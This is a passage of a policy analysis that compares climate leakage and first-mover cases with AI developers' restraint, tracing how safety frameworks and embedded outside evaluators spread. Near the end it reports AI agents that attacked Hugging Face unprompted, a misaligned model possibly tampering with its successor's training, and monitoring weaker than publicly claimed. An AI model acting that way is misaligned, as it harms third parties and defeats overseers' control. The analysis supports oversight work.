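Relocation also takes time, so a study that covers a short period may detect new investment before it detects a change in trade. The European and Chinese results fit this pattern.

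Many after-the-fact studies can't detect leakage through fuel prices. A lower world price affects every firm outside the policy, so comparing some of these firms with others shows no difference. Aichele and Felbermayr explicitly leave this channel out. If Böhringer and Rosendahl are right that it is usually larger than leakage through trade, studies of trade usually miss more than half of the total.

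Comparisons between regulated and unregulated firms can also exaggerate what a policy achieves. Suppose two cement plants each produce 100 tonnes, and a carbon price on one shifts 10 tonnes to the other. The regulated plant now produces 90 tonnes and the other 110. A researcher who treats the second plant as unaffected would conclude that the policy cut production by 20 tonnes, when total production hasn't changed. A comparison between an AI developer that holds back and its competitors would have the same problem, because the competitors may have gained the work it lost.

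### Would stricter limits leak more?

Researchers have found little carbon leakage, and some commentators have therefore called it a "myth". But past policies may have been too weak to cause much, and conditions are changing. Pirlot notes that the EU is gradually replacing free permits with a charge on imports from 2026.

*How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026) describes a simulation of a strict policy, led by researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). In the simulation, a carbon price of $100 a tonne with no charge on imports cuts the EU's own emissions by 505 million tonnes a year, but global emissions by only 305 million. The leakage rate is 40%, well above the average in earlier forecasts. Charging importers for the carbon emitted in producing their goods reduces the rate to 15%.

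Still, the leakage *rate* rises with stricter limits in some models but not others. Branger and Quirion describe one model in which the rate falls from 32% to 27% as Europe's emissions cut grows from 10% to 30%, and another in which it rises from 15% to 21%. A stricter policy can make more firms leave, but it can also make investment in cleaner production worthwhile for firms that stay.

More tonnes would leak in both models because the cut is three times as large, but the net reduction in global emissions would also be larger.

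### Conditions for high leakage, applied to AI

Measured or forecast leakage was highest where buyers saw the products as interchangeable, trade was easy, the policy covered a small area, and nearby producers had spare capacity. Electricity in the north-eastern United States met all four conditions. No comparable study has measured leakage between AI developers, so the comparison below is based on how AI services work.

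AI services meet the condition of being interchangeable for some tasks but not others. Several models can summarise customer emails, but a company working on a problem that only the best model can solve has no substitute until competitors catch up.

**AI services are easy to trade.** Transport costs are close to zero because customers reach most models over the internet. Switching still takes some work, since a business may need to rewrite its instructions to the model, test the results and get approval from its security staff. This is more like changing software suppliers than moving a steel mill, and businesses that already use several models can avoid most of the work.

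One developer's restraint covers only its own share of the market, so even if it has a third, two thirds remain uncovered. In the carbon simulations, leakage fell sharply when the country most able to take over production joined. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement that includes the closest competitor, even if many smaller developers stay out.

When chips are scarce, a rival without spare capacity can't serve all of a restrained developer's customers unless it turns away some of its own, raises prices or uses chips it had reserved for research. This limits leakage when a developer gives up a large volume of ordinary work. It limits leakage much less when a developer refuses a small but dangerous use, because a customer willing to pay enough can still get the computing power. If the work this displaces is harmless, the rival's risk increases even though its total activity stays the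 same.

A pause in training is more like moving a factory than buying electricity from a neighbour. A competitor that wants to take advantage of the pause may need more chips, data centres and researchers, which take months or years to acquire. Chip orders, construction plans and hiring would therefore reveal this kind of leakage earlier than sales or new models would.

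## Companies and countries that moved first on climate

Unlike the firms in the previous section, which faced carbon prices imposed by law, some companies have limited their pollution because investors, campaigners or their own managers wanted it. Their position is closer to that of an AI developer that voluntarily holds back. Most of the studies below found that these companies achieved little. Some sold their dirtiest plants, and others joined voluntary programmes but polluted no less than companies outside them. However, other governments did follow several of those that moved first.

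### Selling the polluting plant

A company can immediately reduce its own pollution by selling a factory, but the factory usually keeps running. *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) examined 888 sales of polluting industrial plants in the United States between 2000 and 2020. It measured the environmental pressure on each company with an index based on factors such as pension-fund ownership, local politics and whether agencies rated the company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. When the index rose by one standard deviation, a company became 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant, but only 9–31% more likely to close one or increase its efforts to reduce pollution.

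The buyers faced less pressure than the sellers. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be privately held, for example, and 4.7 points less likely to have an ESG rating. Many were already suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners of the seller, so the seller could keep using the plant's output.

Duchin and colleagues compared the change in pollution at sold plants with the change at unsold ones, adjusting for differences between chemicals, industries, states and years. They found no difference. That comparison could be misleading if sellers kept the plants they knew how to clean up, or if buyers cut production at their other plants. So they also added up the pollution from all the buyers' and sellers' plants, and this total didn't fall either.

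In the terms used earlier, L and r were both about 1, so the sales moved the harm without reducing it. (The study measured toxic chemicals, which harm people near the plant, and not carbon dioxide.)

The sellers still benefited. Their environmental ratings rose by 160% on average, and their chance of facing enforcement action by the Environmental Protection Agency fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 7%. They also discussed their environmental policies more in calls with investors. Buyers got the plants at a discount. In the earlier draft of the study, sales of non-polluting plants brought no similar improvement in ratings or enforcement, so the sellers' benefits don't seem to come from selling assets in general.

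So raters who looked only at the seller's own plants rewarded it for a change that left total pollution the same. Anyone who judges an AI developer only by its own products could make the same mistake, especially if the developer hands risky work to a partner.

### Oil fields with new owners

*Transferred Emissions*, a 2022 report by Malek, Baxter and colleagues for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American campaign group, examines nearly 3,000 sales of oil and gas assets from 2017 to 2021. It counts the deals in which the seller had a climate commitment that the buyer lacked. These commitments included one on flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at the well, and one on methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipes.

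| Commitment that only the seller had | Deals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ending routine flaring | 298 | $144.9 billion |
| A methane target | 211 | $115.6 billion |
| A net-zero target | 155 | $86.4 billion |
| Membership of a partnership for measuring methane | 150 | $76.8 billion |

A deal can appear in more than one row. On each measure, far fewer deals (between 71 and 119) went in the opposite direction. Deals that weakened at least one commitment rose from 10% of all deals in 2018 to 15% in 2021. Their share of total deal value rose from 15% to 30% over the same period.

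These figures are weaker evidence of leakage than the study of industrial plants. Malek and colleagues classified companies by their commitments in early 2022, even for deals made in 2017, so some sellers had not yet made a commitment when they sold. Companies also sell oil fields to repay debt or pay dividends, and a new owner without a commitment doesn't necessarily emit more.

The report therefore also follows three sales in detail:

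- **Umuechem, Nigeria.** Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold this field in January 2021. Satellites had detected almost no routine flaring there since 2013. After the sale, the field flared about 4.1 million cubic feet of gas a week.
- **Delaware Basin, Texas.** Oasis Petroleum sold wells that flared 11.7% of their gas, compared with 4% for similar producers. Flaring stayed about the same under the new owner, while the rate across the basin fell by 38%.
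- **Permian Basin, Texas.** Apache sold about 2,100 wells, of which 859 were inactive and could leak methane until someone plugged them. At the buyer's past rate, plugging them would take over 120 years.

Only the first case shows an increase. In the second, the harm is an improvement that didn't happen, and Oasis might not have made it either, since its wells were already the worst in their group. The third is a forecast. Malek and colleagues chose from deals they considered risky and acknowledge that the cases don't represent oil and gas sales in general.

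The flaring at Umuechem has continued. Premium Times' *Oil Companies Violate Nigerian Laws, Flare Gas, Face No Sanctions* (2026) describes a farmer whose vegetables wither near the flare and a house 328 metres from it. Residents remember flares from decades ago, so the new owner may have resumed an old practice. A 2021 Nigerian law requires producers to submit plans for ending flaring, but Premium Times found little enforcement. Shell later sold other Nigerian fields, and Hallmark News, whose account also covers selected fields, reports that flaring at one of them was more than 20 times as high the following year.

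A seller could prevent some of this by writing its standards into the contract. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *First climate guidance developed for oil and gas merger and acquisition transactions* (2023), most deals from 2017 to 2021 freed the seller from its climate responsibilities without passing them on to the buyer. An AI developer could attach conditions when it sells a business or licenses a model. If it only turns a customer away, it has no contract with whichever competitor takes the work.

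### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to join. It covered over 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and for years the association expelled nobody for falling short.

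In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used official data on toxic releases from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme, as were larger and better-known ones. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses more slowly.

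Pollution across the industry fell by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after the programme began, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme changed outsiders' behaviour more than members', but non-members could also have sped up after 1990 for other reasons.

The comparison could make Responsible Care look worse than it was, because companies that found pollution hard to reduce may have joined to get help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. When strict local rules force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, for example, joining the programme costs the company less. If the company then joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too,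 for a reason unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Differences in membership that arise this way are better suited to measuring the programme's effect.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger again found no reduction in pollution relative to output, which they approximated by the number of employees. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9%, more than the 6% by which the average plant improved each year. Their method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it easier for the company to clean up others. They ran statistical checks on this assumption, but it may not always hold, because the Japanese companies in the previous section also cut emissions at their unregulated sites.

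Outside inspection didn't clearly solve the problem. From 2005, members had to be certified by an independent auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically detectable effect on average emissions.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's safety association, which one detailed study credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The association had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they competed less with each other. It also twice shared its own critical assessment of a plant with the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Similarly, reports from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit will probably change little unless a regulator, a customer or the company's own board acts on them.

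Regulators may have done more than Responsible Care's members to extend its standards. Quality Digest reports that 87% of the programme went beyond legal requirements in 1988 but only 25% did by 2002, because regulation had caught up. Lawmakers may have borrowed from the programme or reached similar rules on their own. The American Chemistry Council, the trade association, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that its members' greenhouse gas intensity has fallen 14% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, this can't show what the programme contributed.

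### Corporate climate targets

Many companies have set targets for their emissions. The Science Based Targets initiative, a non-profit, checks whether such targets are ambitious enough to fit the Paris Agreement. Bjørn and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, studied 115 companies with approved targets. The companies reported that emissions from the energy they bought had fallen by about 31% between 2015 and 2019.

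Much of this reduction came from buying certificates. A certificate lets its owner claim renewable electricity from a wind or solar farm, wherever the owner's own power comes from. Excluding certificates, the reduction was about 10%. Certificates are often too cheap to lead anyone to build another wind farm, so they mainly change which company can call its electricity clean. As with the sale of a factory, the company's reported emissions fall more than total emissions do.

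Companies also seem to lose little when they miss a target. Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. About 9% reported failure, and another 31% stopped mentioning the target. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) cites their finding that the stock market hardly reacted to failures. Yet announcing the targets had brought the companies better press coverage and higher environmental scores. An AI developer's promise of future restraint could have the same flaw if it earns praise immediately and nobody checks later whether the developer kept it.

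Corporate targets might still influence other companies. Many approved targets cover suppliers' emissions, so a company that sets one has a reason to demand cuts from its suppliers. It has much less power over competitors, because it buys nothing from them. A rising number of targets isn't evidence that they spread from one company to another, since competitors may all be responding to the same investors.

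### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

In 2021, banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with United Nations support. Members promised to cut the emissions linked to their lending and investment to net zero by 2050. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members, which held more than 40% of global banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

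Members of the alliance could still do a good deal of fossil-fuel business. The Environmental Defense Fund's *As Oil Majors Take on Climate Goals* notes that five of the six largest American banks, all of them members, had advised on oil and gas deals worth $566 billion since 2017, though some of that work came before the alliance existed.

The exits began after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024 on a promise to expand oil and gas production. Some American lawmakers had also alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict business. The six largest American banks left between early December 2024 and early January 2025. Canadian banks followed, and then some of the largest European banks.

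The alliance tried to keep its remaining members by asking less of them. Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports that the alliance issued more flexible guidance in April 2025. In August its leaders proposed replacing membership with published guidance that any bank could use, and on 3 October the alliance announced that members had agreed. It closed immediately (Insurance Journal, 2025).

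The American banks may not have copied each other, since they all faced the same political threat, but each exit probably made the next one easier. A bank that stayed had fewer partners to share the criticism with and could expect banks outside the alliance to take more of the business it turned down. ESG Dive (2025) reports that the equivalent alliance for asset managers suspended its activities shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025.

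The antitrust allegations are the part of this story most relevant to AI. A joint limit can look like collusion because it involves an agreement between competitors, which a company limiting itself alone doesn't need. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules also restrict trade associations' power to penalise members, which is part of why voluntary groups have trouble enforcing their rules. AI developers that want to hold back together may need explicit permission from governments.

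### German solar power

Governments can require restraint from everyone within their borders, and they can pay for new technology. Germany subsidized solar power through a law passed in 2000, which guaranteed anyone who fed solar electricity into the grid a fixed price, far above the market price, for 20 years. Other electricity customers covered the difference through their bills.

Gregory Nemet traces what followed in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019). Germany became the world's largest market for solar panels, although it isn't especially sunny. Chinese manufacturers built large factories to supply it, often with German production equipment. Panel prices fell by about 90% in the decade after 2009, and people in countries with weak climate policies bought panels because they were cheap.

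Germany shares the credit for cheaper solar panels with other countries. In Nemet's account, American researchers developed the technology, Japan created an early market for it, and China's manufacturers made it on a huge scale. In an earlier study of the years up to 2001, Nemet attributed 43% of the fall in panel costs to larger factories, 30% to more efficient panels, and only a little to experience in making them. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) estimated that policies to expand the market accounted for roughly 60% of the cost reduction between 1980 and 2012. Their estimate combines the policies of all countries, so it doesn't show what would have happened without Germany's.

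The cheap panels caused negative leakage, and Germany's policy also spread. Spain, Italy and later China introduced similar guaranteed payments, and governments could see from Germany's experience that the scheme worked.

Moving first on solar power was expensive for Germany, which is still paying, under 20-year contracts, for panels installed when prices were several times higher. It also lost most of its panel manufacturing to China. An AI developer that funds and publishes a new safety method faces a similar trade-off, since its competitors will probably adopt the method only if it costs them little or improves their products.

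### California's car standards

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995) for cases where strict rules in a large, rich market lead other governments to tighten theirs. California began regulating car exhaust before the federal government did. Congress let the state keep stricter standards than the rest of the country, and from 1977 it let other states adopt them. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to roughly California's level and again allowed California to set stricter ones.

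Carmakers had a reason to accept stricter rules elsewhere. In an invented example, a company sells a million cars a year in the United States, 100,000 of them in California. Cleaner exhaust equipment costs $200 per car, so building a dirtier version for the other states saves $180 million a year on 900,000 cars. Making a second version adds $150 million a year in engineering and production costs, so the company makes both. Once other states with 200,000 of the sales adopt California's rule, the saving falls to $140 million, and the company does better by building only the clean version.

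A company that has already paid to make its cars cleaner may also want rules that make its competitors do the same. Vogel argues that Germany supported stricter European standards partly because its carmakers were already meeting California's.

Copying is unusually easy to identify here because federal law requires a state that opts for California's standards to adopt them in identical form, which also prevents it from adopting a weaker version. The states' motives are less clear, since many of those that followed had serious smog of their own. The arrangement was also fragile because it relied on federal permission. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that revoked this permission for several of California's newer vehicle rules, which other states had also adopted.

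California had influence because it controlled who could sell cars there. An AI developer has no such control, because its competitors don't need its approval to reach customers. A government or a very large business customer does have that kind of control. If it insisted on a safeguard, developers could build it into the model they sell to everyone, provided that a separate version would cost them more.

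### How carbon pricing spread

The German and Californian cases are famous because others followed, so they can't show how often first movers attract no followers. *Global benefits of the international diffusion of carbon pricing policies* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2023) avoids this problem by including countries that never adopted a carbon price. It estimates how a country's chance of introducing one in a given year changes once other countries, especially nearby ones, have done so.

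The statistical model allows the general chance of adoption to change over time, so the effect of a climate summit that encourages every country at once doesn't count as imitation. The model also adjusts for differences between countries. But it can't fully rule out pressures that affect only one region. For example, the requirements for joining the EU may lead neighbouring countries to act one after another without copying each other.

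One study found that when a country adopts a carbon price, the chance that a neighbour later does the same rises by several percentage points on average. The study calculated that, for most countries, even this increase can lead to larger emissions cuts abroad than at home.

In a hypothetical example, a country emits 50 million tonnes a year, and its carbon price cuts this by 10%, or 5 million tonnes. Its neighbours together emit 2,000 million tonnes, and each becomes 3 percentage points more likely to introduce a policy with the same 10% effect. The expected cut abroad is 3% of 200 million tonnes, or 6 million. This would more than offset leakage even at a rate of 1, where emissions abroad rise by the full 5 million tonnes cut at home. If the country instead emits 2,000 million tonnes and its neighbours together emit 50 million, the cut is 200 million tonnes at home and an expected 0.15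 million abroad.

Small countries therefore gain the most, relative to their own cuts, when other countries follow them. Most countries are small, which helps explain the result. But the result is an average over many possible outcomes, and in the first example the most likely outcome is that no neighbour changes its policy.

### What made others follow

The governments that others followed changed what those others stood to gain or lose. Germany helped make solar power cheaper for everyone. California had a market that carmakers couldn't ignore. Countries with carbon prices could show their neighbours that such a policy was workable, though the diffusion study doesn't establish whether this or something else, such as diplomatic pressure, persuaded the neighbours.

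Members of Responsible Care and the banking alliance gained a better reputation by joining, but they could keep it without changing much. Once membership became a political liability in the United States, American banks had little reason to stay in the alliance. In the leadership experiments, followers also responded more when the leader gave up more to set an example, and companies gave up little by joining these programmes.

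Activity shifted to competitors most clearly when a company sold something the buyer could use immediately. A chemical plant or an oil field keeps its equipment, permits and customers when the owner changes, and buyers under less pressure were willing to take it on. If the company had closed the plant instead, a competitor would have had to build a new one, which is slower and more expensive.

When an AI developer cancels a chip lease or refuses a contract, a competitor can take it over, just as the buyer of a polluting plant can keep running it. A decision not to train a particular model transfers much less to competitors, because there is no model for them to buy.

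## AI safety practices that competitors copied

Anthropic's competitors have adopted two of its safety practices, at least in part. One is a written policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023, that requires stricter safeguards as models become more capable. The other is letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which Amodei promised on 12 September 2026. Neither practice made Anthropic give up much business, so competitors had little to take over. But competitors may have had their own reasons for adopting these practices, and some adopted weaker versions.

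### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The 2023 policy consisted of if-then commitments. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because they were meant for models several generations away. It also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, but dropped that promise in 2026.

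OpenAI published a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. OpenAI would rate each model's risks from low to critical. It would release a model only if safeguards brought every rating to medium or below, and continue developing one only if every rating was high or below. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which named "critical capability levels" at which a model would need more protection. DeepMind called this first version exploratory and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025.

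A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), promised to publish frameworks of their own. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. By March 2025, 12 companies had published a framework. In December 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, updated its comparison of the elements these policies share. The shared elements show that the format spread, but the thresholds may not be equally strict, since each company chose its own.

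In its February 2026 assessment of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. The dates are consistent with this, but Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, and the companies had other reasons to act:

- METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on its policy and was promoting the idea to the whole industry.
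- The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI announced that it was working on one a few days before the summit.
- Google DeepMind published its framework in the same week that governments were preparing the Seoul commitments.

Anthropic may still have helped by showing that a company could write such a policy and stay in business. But nobody knows how much later the other companies would have acted without its example.

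A copied safeguard is better evidence that restraint spreads than a copied document, because a safeguard changes what a model will do for its users. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers. These are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reports that some competitors have since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. The protections were probably easier to copy because their cost, by Anthropic's account, is reasonable.

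### From company policy to law

Governments then made part of the practice compulsory. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, contains a similar requirement. Anthropic believes that voluntary policies, including its own, helped inform these rules.

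A law can apply to companies that would never have followed Anthropic's example, but these laws leave most of the important choices to the developer. Under SB 53, a company must follow the framework it publishes, but it decides which capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards are enough. A developer with lax thresholds can obey the law and still do much less than Anthropic promised in 2023. Responsible Care had the same weakness because it set no targets for pollution.

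### What didn't spread

Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would help governments and companies agree on when AI had become dangerous. Once a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would introduce the safeguards itself and use its test results to persuade others to do the same.

This mostly failed, because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but its own uncertainty gave competitors little reason to act. In the threshold experiments described earlier, groups that didn't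 know where the danger began also usually failed to prevent it.

The most expensive safeguards didn't spread because Anthropic itself couldn't provide them. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also notes that the US federal government had made little progress on AI safety and had shifted its attention to competitiveness and growth.

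In 2026 Anthropic split its policy into a list of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it believes the whole industry should do. Competitors had copied safeguards that a single company could sustain on its own, while the most demanding safeguards went into the industry-wide list.

### Embedded evaluators: the first nine hours

Amodei's 2026 proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than a published policy because it would let outsiders check whether a company kept its safety commitments. Amodei called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would also report incidents and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. He committed Anthropic to this immediately and asked governments to require it of others.

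Other companies' leaders responded within hours of Amodei publishing his essay at 10 a.m. on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 11 a.m. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct but that the details needed working through.

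Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set out five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent and have full editorial control.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise.
- Evaluators must be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited redactions.
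- Companies must not retaliate over unflattering conclusions.
- Evaluators need the same access as highly privileged employees.

The timing makes the letter a useful yardstick, since the signatories wrote these conditions before either Anthropic or OpenAI had announced its terms.

On 22 September OpenAI published its own priorities for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the priorities covered four areas and seven principles, including that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A month after Altman's pledge, OpenAI still hadn't announced any evaluators.

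On 15 October 2026, 33 days after Amodei's commitment, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, 65 days after the commitment, and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

The other large developers are harder to compare. The open letter cites supportive posts by Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, but none by an executive of Meta. METR had worked with both Google and Meta before September, so that earlier work can't count as copying Amodei. Executives can endorse a practice without committing their companies to it, and only a signed agreement with an evaluator would show that Google, Microsoft or SpaceXAI had adopted this one.

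### How much weaker the copy was

The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes Anthropic's arrangement in detail. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** Anthropic decides what evaluators see for a narrow investigation and must approve what they publish.
- **Tier 2:** Evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can remove certain types of information, and they can say publicly whether they think this was justified.
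- **Tier 3:** Evaluators have the publication rights of Tier 2 and roughly the access of an employee.

METR's team is the only one in Tier 3. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

The table compares this arrangement with the open letter and two of OpenAI's pilots. The pilots' terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's own statements.

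| | Open letter's minimum | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Not specified | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Same as highly privileged employees | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
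| Limits on access | Sensitive data about customers and other third parties | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope | OpenAI can decline requests for more |
| Control over publication | Time-limited redactions for a few specified reasons | No veto, but Anthropic decides what fits its redaction categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

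OpenAI's version is weaker. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. On Anthropic's scale, Transluce's access is closest to Tier 1 because OpenAI decides what it sees, but its editorial control is closer to Tier 2.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), written before the pilots began, argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. For instance, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. Transluce will be able to study at least one internal model, but the public will learn only its findings about released models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

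Conversations with employees are another difference. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under these rules, an employee who wants to report a problem that management would rather hide might reasonably stay silent.

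OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Although OpenAI's version is weaker in some respects, it began with four organisations, while Anthropic has given employee-like access to only one. The open letter asks for several. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for METR, which will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well). METR can set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz considers all four assessors good choices but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

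He is more doubtful about Goodfire's independence. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement he compares to contract work, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

Anthropic's arrangements also fall short of the letter in places. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because, it says, evaluators also work with competitors and the information rarely matters for assessing risk. It also makes the final decision about what it may redact. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, does. Anthropic says it would prefer that governments or a fund with several contributors pay evaluators, but neither arrangement exists yet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company plans to propose by 15 December how governments could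 support embedded evaluators.

### What deeper access has revealed

These differences matter only if more access lets an evaluator learn something the public otherwise wouldn't. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest it does.

In October METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because the safeguards worked. 春夏冬 reports that METR had seen unpublished examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring responded, and concluded from them that the monitoring was weaker than the public report suggested. METR had started this review before the new terms, so Anthropic still had the right to block it, but Anthropic didn't remove anything.

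Two more assessments followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but suggested that Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

The second assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than it had described in October. So even the company that introduced the practice sometimes applied it in a weaker form than it had announced.

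METR could at least tell readers about the redactions and publish its main conclusions. According to NPR, the assessment raised concern about how close companies were to letting AI build its successors without human help and led to calls for new regulation.

Placing evaluators inside a company doesn't ensure that they have good methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns against discussing verification before companies make standard claims that anyone could verify. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. If OpenAI's assessors find fewer problems than METR found at Anthropic, OpenAI may be safer, or its assessors may have had less access or used less sensitive tests.

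### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic?

The evidence of imitation is stronger here than for the 2023 policy, because Altman named Amodei and pledged the same unusual form of access two and a half hours after the essay appeared.

However, both companies were responding to the same events. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei gave this attack as one of his two main reasons for slowing down, and he acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic. The attack was also a reason to let outsiders examine training in particular. Apollo argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. OpenAI had more reason than anyone to allow this, since the agents were its own.

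Outside access had already begun. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) notes that METR helped investigate the attack, using company laptops and reading thousands of logs. A METR employee had earlier spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in its internal monitoring. Both companies would therefore probably have expanded outside access somewhat even without the essay.

Politicians were also pressuring the whole industry. When Amodei published his essay, midterm elections were 52 days away and some members of Congress wanted to stay in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. On 15 September, a House committee met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face to discuss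 AI systems escaping control.

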